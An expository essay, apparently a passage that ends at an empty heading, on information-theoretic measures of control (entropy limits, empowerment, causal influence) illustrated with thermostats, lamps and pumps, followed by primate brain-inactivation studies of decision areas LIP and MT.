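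Kennaway describes what the psychologist William Powers called the Test for the Controlled Variable, a way to find a hidden regulator. An experimenter applies a disturbance that should change some variable. If the variable barely changes, that is evidence that something is controlling it, and anything that moves in the opposite direction to the disturbance is probably the regulator's output. For example, a candle placed beside a thermostat hardly warms the thermostat, but the furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat might think the furnace was detecting the candle directly.

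### An effect that depends on a hidden coin

An effect can also disappear from the record without any regulation, if its direction depends on something hidden. Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, with the wiring arranged so that the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Let A be the position of the lower switch, Z the position of the upper switch and E the state of the lamp, each 0 or 1. Then

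E = A XOR Z

where XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose the upper switch, Z, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an experimenter forces the lower switch to 0, the lamp is on whenever Z is 1, which is half the time. If the experimenter forces it to 1, the lamp is on whenever Z is 0, which is also half the time. Both settings give the same distribution, so the interventional number is 0 bits. The observational number is also 0 if people use the lower switch without regard to the upper one.

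Flipping the lower switch always changes the lamp, and this effect appears in the calculation when the experimenter holds the context fixed. When Z is 0, the lamp copies the lower switch, and when Z is 1, it does the opposite. If a fair coin sets the lower switch, the switch carries 1 bit of information about the lamp in either context. The answer therefore depends on whether the experimenter averages over contexts before or after calculating the bits. LuValle and colleagues use the same equation, with random noise in place of the upper switch, to show that an intervention can carry no information about a result even though changing it would have changed the result every time.

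The staircase is easier to study than the thermostat. People put the lower switch in both positions whatever the position of the upper one, so recording the upper switch is enough to reveal the effect without an experiment. Also, a randomly set lower switch carries zero information about the lamp only if the upper switch is in each position exactly half the time. If the upper switch is in one position 90% of the time, the lower switch carries 0.53 bits about the lamp, even for someone who can't see upstairs. With a 60–40 split it still carries 0.03 bits. Defenders of faithfulness have this kind of coincidence in mind, but *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* proposes a weaker assumption under which an analyst can detect such cases and recover part of the causal diagram.

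Suppose the person at the bottom of the stairs can see the upper switch and wants the lamp always on. They set the lower switch to the opposite position every time, so the lamp never goes off. The hidden coin is now a disturbance that the person corrects for, as a thermostat corrects for changes in temperature. Because the lamp is always on, the lower switch carries no information about it, even if the record includes the upper switch.

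### How much it helps to see the disturbance

This is the main example in Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a paper from 2000 about how much a controller gains by seeing what it controls. They measure success as a reduction in entropy, from a disordered starting state X to a more predictable final state E. A blind controller chooses its action without any information about X, while a sighted one can match its action to X. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. The result is an upper limit:

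H(X) − H(E) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes. ΔH_blind is the most that any blind controller could remove, from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the information the controller's action carries about the starting state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than a blind controller could.

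In the thermostat example, X is the disturbance, which has 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller removes none of it, because a fixed heater setting moves the warm and the cold room by the same amount and leaves two equally likely temperatures. The sighted thermostat's output carries 1 bit about the disturbance and removes the whole bit, which is the most the limit allows. Other systems can be controlled without information, such as a car with a handbrake. Pulling the handbrake stops the car from any speed, so a blind controller can remove all the uncertainty about the speed. A steady outcome alone therefore doesn't show that a controller senses anything.

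Touchette and Lloyd gave a second proof in 2004, and its main idea is simple. Consider only the occasions when a sighted controller takes one particular action, a. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always chose a would do, but to a narrower range of starting states. It can't remove more than ΔH_blind from that range. Averaging over the actions gives

H(E | A) ≥ H(X | A) − ΔH_blind

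The final entropy H(E) is at least as large as H(E | A), and substituting it gives the limit. The difference between H(E) and H(E | A) is I(A; E), the observational control information. Keeping that term in the calculation gives a tighter limit:

H(X) − H(E) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A) − I(A; E)

So any information the output still carries about the outcome is subtracted from what the controller removes. When the thermostat misreads the weather one time in ten, its output carries 0.53 bits about the disturbance but removes only 0.43 bits of the outcome's entropy. The missing 0.10 bits are its observational control information. Touchette and Lloyd prove a似 similar result in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If every action changes the entropy by the same amount, a controller gets the full value of its information if and only if its action carries no information about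 the outcome.

In one of their examples, the disturbance and the sensor's error are normally distributed with equal variance, so the sensor reading carries 0.5 bits about the disturbance. A controller that subtracts the whole reading cancels the disturbance but adds the sensor's error, which is just as large, so it removes no entropy. If it subtracts half of the reading, it halves the variance and removes the full 0.5 bits. Its correction is then uncorrelated with the error that remains. Rowe similarly says that a good driver's remaining changes in speed should be uncorrelated with anything the driver can see.

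Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than limiting entropy. Their result gives a necessary condition for control, and so does a 2026 theorem by LuValle and colleagues about the information a successful regulator needs.

The condition is most demanding in chaotic systems, where small errors grow. If an error doubles at every step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from increasing, and a blind controller can't stop it at all. Lozano-Durán and Arranz built on this approach to study turbulence. They treated control as reducing uncertainty about a flow, given what the sensors measure and the actuators do. They applied this to reducing drag in a simulated flow along a wall, using opposition control, in which the wall blows or sucks fluid against the motion that the sensors detect nearby.

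## How is the interventional number calculated, and what has to be chosen?

To calculate the interventional number, an experimenter forces outputs at random, records which external state follows each one, and computes the mutual information between outputs and states. The arithmetic is short, but the choices that come before it are harder because the same mechanism can score close to zero or close to its maximum depending on how often the experimenter forces each output.

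Take a hallway lamp with an unreliable button. If someone presses the button, the lamp is on a second later nine times in ten. If nobody presses it, the lamp comes on anyway one time in ten. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the external state and the horizon. Here E is whether the lamp is on, and the horizon is one second.
2. Choose the protocol, q. Suppose a fair coin decides between pressing the button and leaving it alone.
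3. Force whichever output the coin picks, regardless of whether anybody wants light.
4. Count how often each external state follows each output. In 1,000 trials, the lamp would be on after about 450 of 500 presses, and in about 50 of the 500 trials without a press.
5. Calculate the entropy of E over all the trials, and subtract the average entropy that remains for someone who knows which output the experimenter forced:

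I_q(A → E) = H_q(E) − Σ q(a) H(E | do(a))

The lamp is on in half of all trials, so H_q(E) is 1 bit. After either output, one lamp state is nine times as likely as the other, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The button therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the lamp.

Small samples make this number too high, because chance produces some association. If a button had no effect on a lamp that was on half the time, the estimate from 20 trials would still average about 0.04 bits.

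### How the protocol changes the answer

If the experimenter instead presses the button in only 1% of trials, the lamp is on in 10.8% of all trials, which gives an entropy of 0.494 bits. Subtracting the same remainder as before, 0.469 bits, leaves 0.025 bits. The button works exactly as it did, but the number has fallen to about a twentieth of its earlier value because an output that hardly ever varies can't carry much information.

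The experimenter doesn't need a new experiment for each protocol. The probabilities p(e | do(a)) depend only on the mechanism, so 500 trials of each output are enough to calculate the number for any q. This equal split also works better than following the 1% protocol literally, since 1,000 trials would then include only about ten presses. The protocol affects the size of the number, but if two outputs lead to different distributions of E, the number is above zero under every protocol that gives both a nonzero probability.

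The choice of protocol depends on the question. For example, a control panel might have ten buttons, one that opens a valve and nine that close it. The buttons never fail, and the operator presses the opening button one time in a hundred.

| Question | Protocol | Bits about the valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual control | The operator's own frequencies | 0.08 |
| Potential control | All ten buttons equally likely | 0.47 |
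| Greatest possible control | The opening button half the time | 1 |

Actual control keeps the operator's press frequencies but makes each press independent of the operator's reasons. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, prefer this protocol for measuring causal strength. They point out that the maximum over all protocols gives weight to outputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

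If every output is made equally likely, the result depends on how the outputs are counted. If an engineer replaced the nine closing buttons with one, potential control would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the operator could do nothing new. The same problem arises when an intervention acts on a summary of many details. For example, setting the temperature of a gas means choosing one of countless arrangements of particle velocities. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) choose a distribution over the detailed interventions, and in practice they make it uniform.

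Duplicate buttons make no difference to the greatest possible control, which is the agent's empowerment:

Empowerment = max over q of I_q(A → E)

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put. Nothing on the grid is random, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. It can reach 5 cells in one step, which gives 2.32 bits, and 13 cells in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits. A uniform protocol over all 25 pairs of moves gives only 3.54 bits, because five of the pairs return the agent to its starting cell.

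The choice of external state, E, also changes the result in the grid. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent can push. If E is only the agent's position, its empowerment over five steps is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. If E also includes the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can reach the same cell with the box in different places.

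### Two baselines for the same experiment

Ay and Polani's information flow is the interventional number for actual control, I_q with the agent's own frequencies as the protocol.

Causal information gain, from Simoes and colleagues, has a different starting point:

I_c = H(E) − Σ q(a) H(E | do(a))

Here H(E) is the entropy of the external state when nobody intervenes. The interventional calculation instead starts from H_q(E), the entropy of that state during the experiment.

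This explains why the ice-cream shop's advertising can score either 0.5 or 0.41 bits when a fair coin decides whether to advertise. Under the coin, sales are low on a quarter of days, medium on half and high on a quarter, an entropy of 1.5 bits. The weather leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for someone who knows whether the shop advertised, so the mutual information is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. In the undisturbed shop, which advertises one day in four, sales have an entropy of only 1.41 bits, and the gain is 1.41 − 1 = 0.41 bits. The coin made sales harder to predict, and mutual information includes the 0.09 bits of uncertainty that the coin added. In general,

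I_q − I_c = H_q(E) − H(E)

The difference can be large. Suppose nobody normally presses the hallway button. The lamp is then on 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Forcing a press raises this to 90%, which has the same entropy. The causal information gain is therefore zero under every protocol, even though pressing the button makes light much more likely. Simoes and colleagues use a three-variable example to prove that the gain can be zero even when there is an effect.

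The gain can also be negative. A perfect thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, so H(E) is 0. When an experimenter sets the heater by coin flip instead, the heater no longer cancels out the weather, and 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature remains whichever setting the coin picks. The gain is 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

| Output, forced by a fair coin | Mutual information | Causal information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
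| Hallway button that nobody normally presses | 0.53 | 0 |
| Advertising | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Perfect thermostat's heater | 0.5 | −1 |

Mutual information is the better test of whether an output has any effect on the distribution of E. The gain shows whether taking over the output would make the outcome more predictable than it is now. For the thermostat, the gain of −1 is useful because it shows that the intervention destroys a regulator.

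The gain can also describe a single action, whereas the mutual information is zero if the protocol always forces the same output, because the output doesn't vary. Simoes and colleagues give the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make an MRI scan clearer. Its benefit can be measured by comparing the uncertainty about a disease after an ordinary scan with the uncertainty after a scan with the injection. No coin flip is needed to choose the action, because the comparison is between one action and normal practice.

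Simoes and colleagues were surprised that the gain can be larger for a distant effect than for the intermediate step that leads to it. For example, a drinks machine might have a lever with two positions that customers use equally often. One position gives tea or coffee with equal probability, and the other gives cold water. The drink has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and its temperature (hot or cold) has an entropy of 1 bit. Fixing the lever in the tea-or-coffee position leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the drink but none about its temperature. The gain is therefore 0.5 bits for the drink and 1 bit for its temperature, even though the lever affects the temperature only through the drink.

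Philosophers of science developed a related measure, causal specificity. According to Simoes and colleagues, Griffiths and colleagues in effect calculated

H(E) − (1/n) Σ H(E | do(a))

where n is the number of possible settings, so that every setting counts equally. A perfectly specific cause would leave no doubt about the effect, and no two of its settings would have the same effect. The valve panel meets only the first condition, since nine buttons do the same thing. Its score of 1 bit for greatest possible control is the most that any panel could achieve with a two-position valve, and it doesn't reveal the duplication.

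In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat argues that specificity has at least two meanings and that most information-theoretic measures capture only one of them. Variation of information, H(E | A) + H(A | E), also counts the uncertainty about the cause that remains when the effect is known. If the operator opens the valve half the time and otherwise picks a closing button at random, the variation of information is 1.6 bits. It would be zero if there were only one button for each valve position.

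### Cutting the wire instead of forcing the output

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram by treating it as a wire. They cut the wire from A to E and leave the rest of the system running. Then they feed the open end with values drawn at random from A's usual frequencies. The causal influence is the relative entropy between the original system and the altered one, a measure in bits of how much their probabilities differ. If Z stands for the other direct causes of E, this is

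C(A → E) = Σ p(a, z) p(e | a, z) log₂ [ p(e | a, z) / Σ p(a′) p(e | a′, z) ]

In the thermostat example, Z is the weather. When the wire is cut, the thermostat still senses the weather and sends its signal, but the heater receives a random signal instead. On a warm day, the probability that the room is exactly on target would fall from 1 to ½. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and the same holds on cold days, so the causal influence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

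Janzing and colleagues started from five postulates about causal strength and chose a measure that satisfies them all:

- If an arrow has zero strength, deleting it leaves a diagram that still fits the data.
- If A → E is the whole diagram, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information I(A; E).
- The strength depends only on how E responds to its direct causes and on how often those causes occur together.
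- The strength is at least as large as the mutual information between A and E given E's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has no influence as a whole, no arrow in it has any influence.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure has to satisfy these postulates, but the first is hard to give up. Information flow violates it in the case of the staircase lamp, which is on when its two switches are in different positions. If the upper switch is equally likely to be in either position, the information flow from the lower switch to the lamp is zero. But deleting the arrow between them would make the diagram inconsistent with the record, because anyone who can see the upper switch can infer the lamp's state from the lower one.

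Ay and Polani's second version of information flow imposes a value on the other cause as well as on A. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes the experimenter as setting the other cause and then randomising A with the frequencies A has in that situation. This gives the right answer on the staircase, where the flow becomes 1 bit. It fails for the thermostat, which always responds to a given weather with the one heater setting that cancels it. Once the experimenter sets the weather, A has only one value to draw from, so the flow is zero.

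| Measure, in bits | Advertising (one day in four) | Perfect thermostat | Lower staircase switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information flow | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Information flow, other cause imposed | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal information gain | 0.41 | −1 | 0 |
| Causal influence | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first four rows use each agent's own frequencies, and the staircase column assumes that people put each switch in either position equally often. The advertising figure is 0.81 because, if the temperature is known, you can tell exactly from sales whether the shop advertised, and three-to-one odds have an entropy of 0.81 bits.

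Causal influence is the only measure in the table that is well above zero in all three cases, but it requires the most knowledge. Its formula uses p(e | a, z) for combinations that may never occur, such as a warm day with the thermostat's heater turned up. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities can't be estimated from a record, even by someone who knows the whole causal diagram. The measure also applies to particular arrows, so if an output acts on E only through an intermediate variable, there is no direct arrow to cut. Forcing the output still captures its total effect.

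Dividing control among several outputs is also difficult. By the chain rule, the mutual information that two variables together carry about a third equals what the first carries plus what the second adds. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) explains that information flow doesn't generally obey this rule, and derives a different flow measure that does. The new measure also has the properties that Janzing and colleagues asked for.

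### Averaging over contexts

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from how each measure treats context, the state of everything else at the moment of the intervention. An experimenter can pool all the trials and calculate one number, or calculate a number within each context and average the results. LuValle and colleagues average within contexts:

average score = Σ p(c) I_q(A → E | c)

As long as the experimenter chooses the forced output independently of the context, this average can't be lower than the pooled number. This is because the context alone gives no information about the forced output, while the context and E together give at least as much as E alone. For the thermostat's heater, pooling gives 0.5 bits and averaging within each kind of weather gives 1 bit.

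LuValle and colleagues studied rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1 and change according to fixed rules. They flip one cell with probability 1/2. Nothing after that is random, so a later cell scores 1 bit if the flip changes it and 0 bits if it doesn't. The average over contexts is therefore the fraction of contexts in which the flip makes a difference. They can calculate it by running each starting state twice, once with the flip and once without, and don't need to estimate any probabilities within a context.

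The context should include only what is already settled when the experimenter intervenes. Suppose the hallway button's fault reverses the lamp at random one time in ten. If an experimenter counted each reversal as part of the context, the button would score 1 bit instead of 0.53, because its effect would be certain once the experimenter knew whether that press would be reversed. But nobody who presses the button knows whether it is about to fail. LuValle and colleagues therefore leave future noise out of the context and average over it.

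Averaging over contexts can also make influence look mutual when it never is. Suppose that in half of all contexts an agent affects its surroundings but they don't affect it, and in the other half the reverse is true. Both averages are positive, even though influence runs only one way in each context. LuValle and colleagues recommend checking the individual contexts before claiming that influence is mutual.

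Sometimes the number for a single context is the useful one. A robot arm can move a cup only when it is close enough to reach it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots in simulation to learn faster by concentrating on such moments. They defined the arm's influence in a situation s as

C(s) = I(A; E | s)

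with E as the object's next position and with actions drawn uniformly from everything the arm can do. A neural network learned to predict the object's next position from the situation and the action. To score a situation, the program sampled many possible actions and measured how much the predictions for individual actions differed from their average.

The uniform protocol was safe here because Seitzer and colleagues mainly needed to know whether the arm had any influence. They proved that every protocol that gives each action a nonzero probability leads to the same answer. In a simulated task of picking up and placing an object, their detector had an average precision of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for a method based on contact between the arm and the object. Both were scored against a rule of thumb about how far the arm could move in one step, so the test was not exact.

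Their measure scores situations and can't be used to identify which action made the difference. If the arm is next to a cup and moves away, the situation still scores highly, because another action would have moved the cup.

### Forcing a sequence or replacing the rule

Most agents emit many outputs and react to what happens between them. An experimenter can force a whole sequence of outputs, or can replace the rule the agent uses to choose them while still letting it react. The two methods can give completely different results.

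Suppose a person at the bottom of the stairs gets two moves with the lower switch, without knowing the position of the upper one. E is the state of the lamp after the second move. If the experimenter dictates both moves in advance, E still depends on the unknown upper switch, and the sequence of moves carries 0 bits about E. Suppose the experimenter instead flips a coin to choose between the rule "look at the lamp after your first move, then make sure it ends up on" and the same rule for off. The lamp always ends up as the rule requires, so the choice of rule carries 1 bit about E.

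The thermostat shows the same contrast. Forcing its heater setting gives 0.5 bits about the room's temperature. Choosing its target of 19 or 21 degrees by coin flip and letting it control the heater gives 1 bit, provided the heater is strong enough, because the thermostat cancels the effect of the weather at either target. Forcing individual outputs can therefore greatly understate the control an agent has when it can observe the effects of its outputs.

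In Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment, the agent commits to a sequence of actions without looking, so the person on the stairs has zero empowerment over the final state of the lamp. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* describes how Capdepuy extended the definition in 2011 to agents that react. Once an agent reacts, ordinary mutual information also counts the world's influence on the agent. For example, an agent that repeats each toss of a coin one step later shares almost one bit per toss with the coin but has no effect on it. Capdepuy therefore used directed information:

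I(Aⁿ → Eⁿ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Eᵢ | E₁…Eᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, this adds the information that the outputs so far give about the current external state, beyond what earlier external states already give. For the agent that repeats coin tosses, the total is zero because its outputs never help predict the next toss.

Directed information still measures association. Janzing and colleagues point out that it misses the influence between Ay and Polani's two copying variables because it conditions on the past. A hidden common cause can produce the opposite error, making it indicate influence where there is none. To interpret it causally, the experimenter needs to build some independent randomness into the agent's choices.

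The formula also requires both sequences to start at the beginning and to have the same length. Abel and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalised it to any two stretches of time. For outputs from step r to step s and external states from step u to step v, they define

Σ I(Aᵣ…A_min(s,i) ; Eᵢ | A₁…Aᵣ₋₁, E₁…Eᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from the later of r and u up to v. The sum holds fixed all outputs before the chosen stretch, since they might have affected both sides. If the external states all come before the outputs, the result is zero, as it should be.

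This definition can miss effects that last. Suppose a heater warms a room at noon, and the room stays at that temperature until one o'clock. The noon setting determines the temperature at one o'clock, but it scores zero because the formula holds fixed the temperature at 12:59, which also determines the temperature at one o'clock. The interventional number at a horizon of one hour would count the whole effect, because it compares only the forced setting with the later temperature.

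### What the bits leave out

The number of bits doesn't show the direction of an effect. Suppose an electrician reversed the hallway button's effect, so that the lamp was on one time in ten after a press and nine times in ten without one. The button would still carry 0.53 bits.

The number doesn't measure the size of an effect either. A heater setting that changes a room's temperature by a hundredth of a degree carries a full bit, as much as one that changes it by ten degrees, if nothing else affects the temperature and the thermometer is precise enough. Rare but serious effects score especially low. Suppose pressing a button raises the chance of a boiler explosion from zero to 1 in 100. Under a protocol that uses a fair coin to decide whether to press it, the button carries only 0.005 bits about whether the boiler explodes, even though it causes every explosion.

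An average causal effect is more useful in such cases. It is the difference in the average outcome between two forced outputs, and it doesn't depend on the protocol. For the hallway button it is 80 percentage points, whether the experimenter presses the button half the time or 1% of the time. But it misses effects that change only the spread of the outcomes, and with more than two outputs there are several differences to report. The safest practice is to publish all the probabilities p(e | do(a)) alongside the number of bits, so that anyone can calculate either figure.

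Even a complete table of probabilities doesn't show whether an effect is good. LuValle and colleagues compared two controllers that each had to match a random challenge of 0 or 1. Both sensed the challenge with 10% error, passed it on internally with 5% error and acted on it with 10% error, but one reversed its action. The three stages carried 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits in both controllers, yet the normal one succeeded 78.8% of the time and the reversed one 21.2%. Without errors, every stage in both controllers would carry the maximum of 1 bit, and the normal controller would always succeed while the reversed one would always fail.

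## What do perturbation, ablation and randomisation each show?

Perturbation shows how an outcome responds to small changes in an output. Ablation shows what is lost when the output is removed, and randomisation shows the average effect over a chosen range of outputs. Because the three methods measure different things, they can give opposite results for the same machine.

In a perturbation, the experimenter makes a small change to the agent's output while the agent runs as usual, such as turning a heater up one notch. The result describes the effect near normal behaviour and may not hold for larger changes. In an ablation, the experimenter removes the output or whatever produces it, as Shimmura and colleagues did when they took the top rooster out of the room. The rest of the system can still react, so an ablation measures only the loss that those reactions don't make up for. In a randomisation,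 the experimenter draws outputs from a protocol, q, and calculates the interventional number.

Experimenters often combine these methods, for example by tossing a coin before each trial to decide whether to perturb. Without the coin, they might perturb mostly at times that were already unusual.

### Two pumps and one tank

A tank holds 1,000 litres and loses 6 litres a minute through a drain. Two pumps, A and B, each deliver 10 litres a minute, and the surplus runs off through an overflow. The external state is whether the tank is full a day later.

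| What the experimenter does | Litres pumped in per minute | Tank a day later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | Full |
| Turns pump A down by a tenth | 19 | Full |
| Removes pump A | 10 | Full |
| Removes pump B | 10 | Full |
| Removes both pumps | 0 | Empty |

The pumps matter as a pair, but testing them one at a time would not show this, because neither makes a difference while the other is running.

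Now suppose we flip a separate fair coin for each of the two pumps every day to determine whether it runs. The tank is empty only when neither pump runs, which happens one day in four, so the entropy of the tank's state is 0.81 bits. If pump A ran, the tank is certainly full, which leaves 0 bits. If it didn't, the tank is equally likely to be full or empty, which leaves 1 bit. The two cases are equally likely, so an average of 0.5 bits remains once we know whether pump A ran. Pump A therefore provides 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits of information about the tank, and the two pumps together provide all 0.81.

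Randomising pump A alone would not have revealed the backup. Pump A carries 0 bits while pump B runs every day, and only 0.005 bits if B fails on one day in a hundred. The experimenter has to vary both outputs at once to discover a backup.

Sometimes the experimenter also has to look at several outcomes together. LuValle and colleagues describe an intervention that affects two recipients, one holding only random noise and the other holding the same noise combined with the intervention. Neither recipient alone carries information about the intervention, but together they carry 1 bit, like an encrypted message and its key.

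A backup can also start late. Suppose pump B is normally off, and a float switch starts it when the tank is half empty. If somebody removes pump A, the level falls to 64% after one hour and 50% after 83 minutes. Pump B then starts and refills the tank in about two hours. An engineer who checked only the next day would find a full tank and couldn't tell whether pump A had been useless or pump B had taken over.

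### The brain area that predicted choices

Neuroscientists have faced this problem with part of the monkey brain. The boundary goes around that part, the output is the firing of its neurons, and the external state is the monkey's choice.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to report it by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to motion in particular directions, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity rises or falls while the monkey decides, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence.

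They measured prediction with choice probability. For two trials with identical motion but different choices, this is the chance of correctly guessing from a neuron's activity which trial ended in which choice, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. If activity is normally distributed with the same spread for both choices, a neuron at the LIP average carries about 0.09 bits of information about the choice, and one at the MT average carries less than 0.004.

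Then they injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and silenced tissue out to about 2.5 millimetres from the injection. In every session, electrodes beside the needle confirmed that nearby neurons had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% |

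The 3.7% loss in LIP was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judging by the test statistic that Katz and colleagues report, their data are compatible with losses of up to about 9%, so they had enough sessions to rule out an effect as large as the one in MT. Silencing LIP also didn't shift the monkeys' choices towards one side.

The drug did affect behaviour in a simpler task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often. Katz and colleagues also checked whether other brain areas were compensating for the silenced LIP. They placed both targets on the side opposite it, so that the other hemisphere could help less, and performance still didn't clearly change. They also looked for a deficit that faded during a session or from one session to the next, testing the monkeys during the infusion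 in 13 sessions, and found none.

They concluded that LIP's signals don't appear to be critical for these decisions, but said that other areas working in parallel might make LIP unnecessary.

### A deficit that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that other neurons could take over when LIP was silenced. They mapped the LIP neurons in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys and silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. In three monkeys they typically injected 20 microlitres of muscimol solution, compared with Katz and colleagues' average of 7.4. In the fourth, they gave the neurons an engineered receptor that suppresses firing when the animal receives the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came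 first.

In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80% to 100% on the other side. The bias usually shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was smaller in later sessions.

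The drug was still silencing the neurons when the bias disappeared. At the end of some sessions, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side, and both still strongly preferred the unaffected side. So the recovery was specific to the task.

Fading alone doesn't explain why Katz and colleagues found nothing, because they examined early trials too. Jeurissen and colleagues have to add that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working to compensate almost at once. Some evidence comes from a session in which they injected only 8 microlitres, close to the earlier average, and saw no effect on behaviour. But this was that monkey's fourth session, and its bias had been shrinking anyway. Better evidence comes from the fourth monkey, whose bias grew with the dose of clozapine. Katz and colleagues, however, had found no relation between dose and effect, and thought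 their doses were already past the point where more would matter.

The two groups also disagree about what a bias means. When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP in one hemisphere, they found a consistent preference for one side, but no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. They argue that LIP could still weigh evidence, because LIP in the other hemisphere also represents the evidence for both options. Silencing only one hemisphere should therefore mainly produce a bias. A sceptic could say the bias shows that LIP directs attention to one side of the world and has little to do with weighing evidence.

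I think the experiments show that LIP can influence these choices and that a monkey can learn to make them without most of LIP on one side of the brain. Jeurissen and colleagues make the general point that "causation does not imply necessity". It is still unsettled whether LIP weighs the evidence.

### Small changes to the same areas

Perturbation had already suggested that LIP has an effect. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, passed a weak current through LIP on a random half of trials. On those trials, the monkeys were slightly more likely to choose the target that the stimulated neurons represent. The shift was equivalent to having an extra 2.1% of the dots move toward that target for one monkey, and 1.0% for the other. The current also sped up choices of that target and slowed choices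 of the other. It didn't change the monkeys' timing when they only had to look at a single target, so it wasn't simply triggering eye movements.

Stimulating MT affected choices much more than stimulating LIP did. At sites where stimulation affected timing about equally in the two areas, stimulating MT shifted choices by the equivalent of 11.1% of the dots, and stimulating LIP shifted them by 1.6%. Katz and colleagues object that current spreads along nerve fibres to connected areas, so stimulating LIP doesn't prove that LIP itself produced the shift.

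The effect of a small ablation can fade, even in MT. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used a light-sensitive protein to suppress small clusters of MT neurons on a random half of trials. In the first 500 trials of a session, the light shifted choices by the equivalent of 3.5% of the dots. After that, the shift was 0.7%, indistinguishable from zero, although the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly as before. In an earlier experiment, the effect of electrical stimulation had not faded.

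Everyone in this dispute accepts that MT matters for judging motion, so a fading effect is not evidence that an area is irrelevant. The light reached at most half a millimetre, while the muscimol that Katz and colleagues used reached 2.5 millimetres and caused a lasting deficit. The rest of MT may be able to compensate for the loss of a small cluster, as one pump compensates for the other, but not for the loss of a large part of the area.

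Fetsch and colleagues also found a much faster recovery, which is harder to explain. The light shifted choices when the moving dots were visible for less than about a third of a second, but had no detectable effect when they stayed on longer. The experimenters mixed short and long trials at random, so the monkey couldn't have known at the start of a trial how long the dots would last.

### Later tests

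Katz and colleagues had put one of the choice targets, but not the moving pattern, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons serve. In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, Zhou and Freedman (2019) objected that this tests where the monkey decides to look, not how it evaluates what it sees. Their monkeys learned to look at a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, and at a red one if they moved the opposite way, as the University of Chicago describes. Silencing LIP did impair these decisions, mainly by impairing the monkeys' evaluation of what they saw.

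Brain scans give some support to the idea of a backup. According to the review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, several other areas in both hemispheres became more active when monkeys with a silenced LIP chose a target on the affected side. But this extra activity is only correlated with the choice, as LIP's own signals are. Silencing LIP and a suspected backup together would be a stronger test.

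Silencing an area can also show which of the signals recorded there originate outside it. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials, voltage fluctuations that persist when nearby neurons stop firing because they partly reflect input from elsewhere. They silenced MT in two monkeys and V4, an area that responds to shapes, in two others. Before silencing, fast fluctuations (70 to 150 cycles a second) predicted choices with a choice probability of 0.521, which fell to chance (0.501) afterwards. The choice probability for slower fluctuations (30 to 70 cycles a second) did not change reliably, going from 0.526 to 0.521.

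The slower signal can't have affected the choice through the firing of local neurons, because they weren't firing. The evidence about the fast signal is weaker. That signal depends on local firing, so it would have vanished when the firing stopped even if the monkey's choice had never depended on the signal.

### What replaces a removed output

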